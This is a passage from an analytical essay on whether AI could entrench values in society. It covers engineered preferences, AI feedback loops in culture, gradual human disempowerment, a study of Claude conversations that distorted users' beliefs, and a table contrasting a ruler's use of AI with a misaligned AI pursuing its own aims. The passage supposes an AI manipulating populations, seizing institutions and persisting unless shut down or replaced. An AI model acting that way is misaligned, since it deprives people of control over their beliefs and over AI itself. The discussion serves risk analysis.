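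MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove the uncertainty about the young. He expects most future minds to be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship whose citizens were designed this way would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel. The historical cases provide little evidence about this, since no ruler has ever been able to design a subject. But designing people would also be quite different from persuading them, and nobody can do it yet.

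### Changing how people live

An AI might not need to argue for its values if it could change the conditions in which people form their own. Some lasting changes in values seem to have happened this way. Even East Germans who opposed their government expected the state to provide for them, probably because it always had. In France, railways and jobs helped make villagers French.

Rulers who changed daily life often produced values they had not intended. The Soviet collective, for instance, may have taught people to hide their real selves from the group. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast much better and make far fewer mistakes. That might help, but nobody has shown that an AI can predict how a new way of life will alter people's values decades later.

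AI may already be affecting culture without anyone planning it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University on feedback loops, in which AI output shapes what people produce and so reinforces particular values or practices. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which Qiu co-wrote, found that the variety of ideas in conversations with GPT models dropped after new versions came out. The drop is consistent with such a feedback loop, but people may instead have begun using the new models for different tasks.

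Narayanan and Kapoor think any large change in how people live will take decades. Factory owners had electricity for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised productivity, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. *AI is not normal technology* answers that slow adoption reflects institutions more than AI, and that slow change can still be radical.

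People can ask a chatbot for advice without first redesigning a factory, and most of the young people in Gallup's survey had already asked one. An AI that could wait for generations also wouldn't need to change people's values quickly. But a slow change would give people more time to notice and respond, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on that.

### Settling for contentment

Lutheran pastors and the Bolsheviks wanted true believers, but an AI might want only to be left alone. If it needed land, electricity or control of some institutions, it might be enough for people not to object. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, classifies lasting dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. A contented population might never try to leave one.

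By this lower standard, the historical cases are much less reassuring. Governments produced outward conformity almost everywhere, often for decades, and West German television seems to have made East Germans more content without requiring them to adopt any belief.

However, contentment didn't save East Germany's government, and people who merely acquiesce can still act on their old values when circumstances change. But such actions mattered in 1989 partly because the government depended on people, including the security forces in Leipzig, who had to decide whether to shoot. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that states and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, people could gradually lose influence without any AI plotting against them, and might then be unable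 to get it back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite because they think controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

Some early evidence shows people giving up their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these became more common over time, and users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. The researchers mostly could not see what people did afterwards, but their results suggest that people may not resist influence they enjoy.

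### A ruler's aims or the AI's own

Some of these arguments depend on who is in charge. *Ideological engineering and social control* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers governments that use AI to model how people will react and to test propaganda before releasing it. One reader replied that governments have always had more resources than dissidents, and that dissenting ideas have spread anyway. The table compares a government using AI in this way with a misaligned AI pursuing its own aims.

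| Argument | A ruler using AI | An AI with its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| People discount sources they distrust | Applies where people already distrust the ruler | Applies once people know its aims |
| Rival AIs help people resist | Weak if the ruler can block them | Strong unless the rivals share its aims |
| Succession ends projects | Applies as long as rulers age and need heirs | Applies only if its successors' aims drift |
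| It can change how people live | Yes, through the state | Only after it gains control of institutions |
| Contentment is enough | Sometimes, but many rulers have wanted believers | Probably, if it needs nothing else from people |
| It can wait for new generations | Only if the heirs stay committed | Only if nobody shuts it down or replaces it |

AI could help a ruler with succession too. 80,000 Hours points out that better lie detection would let a regime exclude anyone who wasn't a true believer, so an ageing dictator could avoid choosing an heir who was only pretending to believe. The ruler could also leave an AI to enforce his wishes after his death.

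For that, a ruler would need an AI that reliably did what he wanted. Better alignment methods would therefore reduce the risk from a misaligned AI but make his project easier. If he misjudged the AI's aims, the two dangers would combine, because he would have given a misaligned AI his schools, police and records of what each person thinks.
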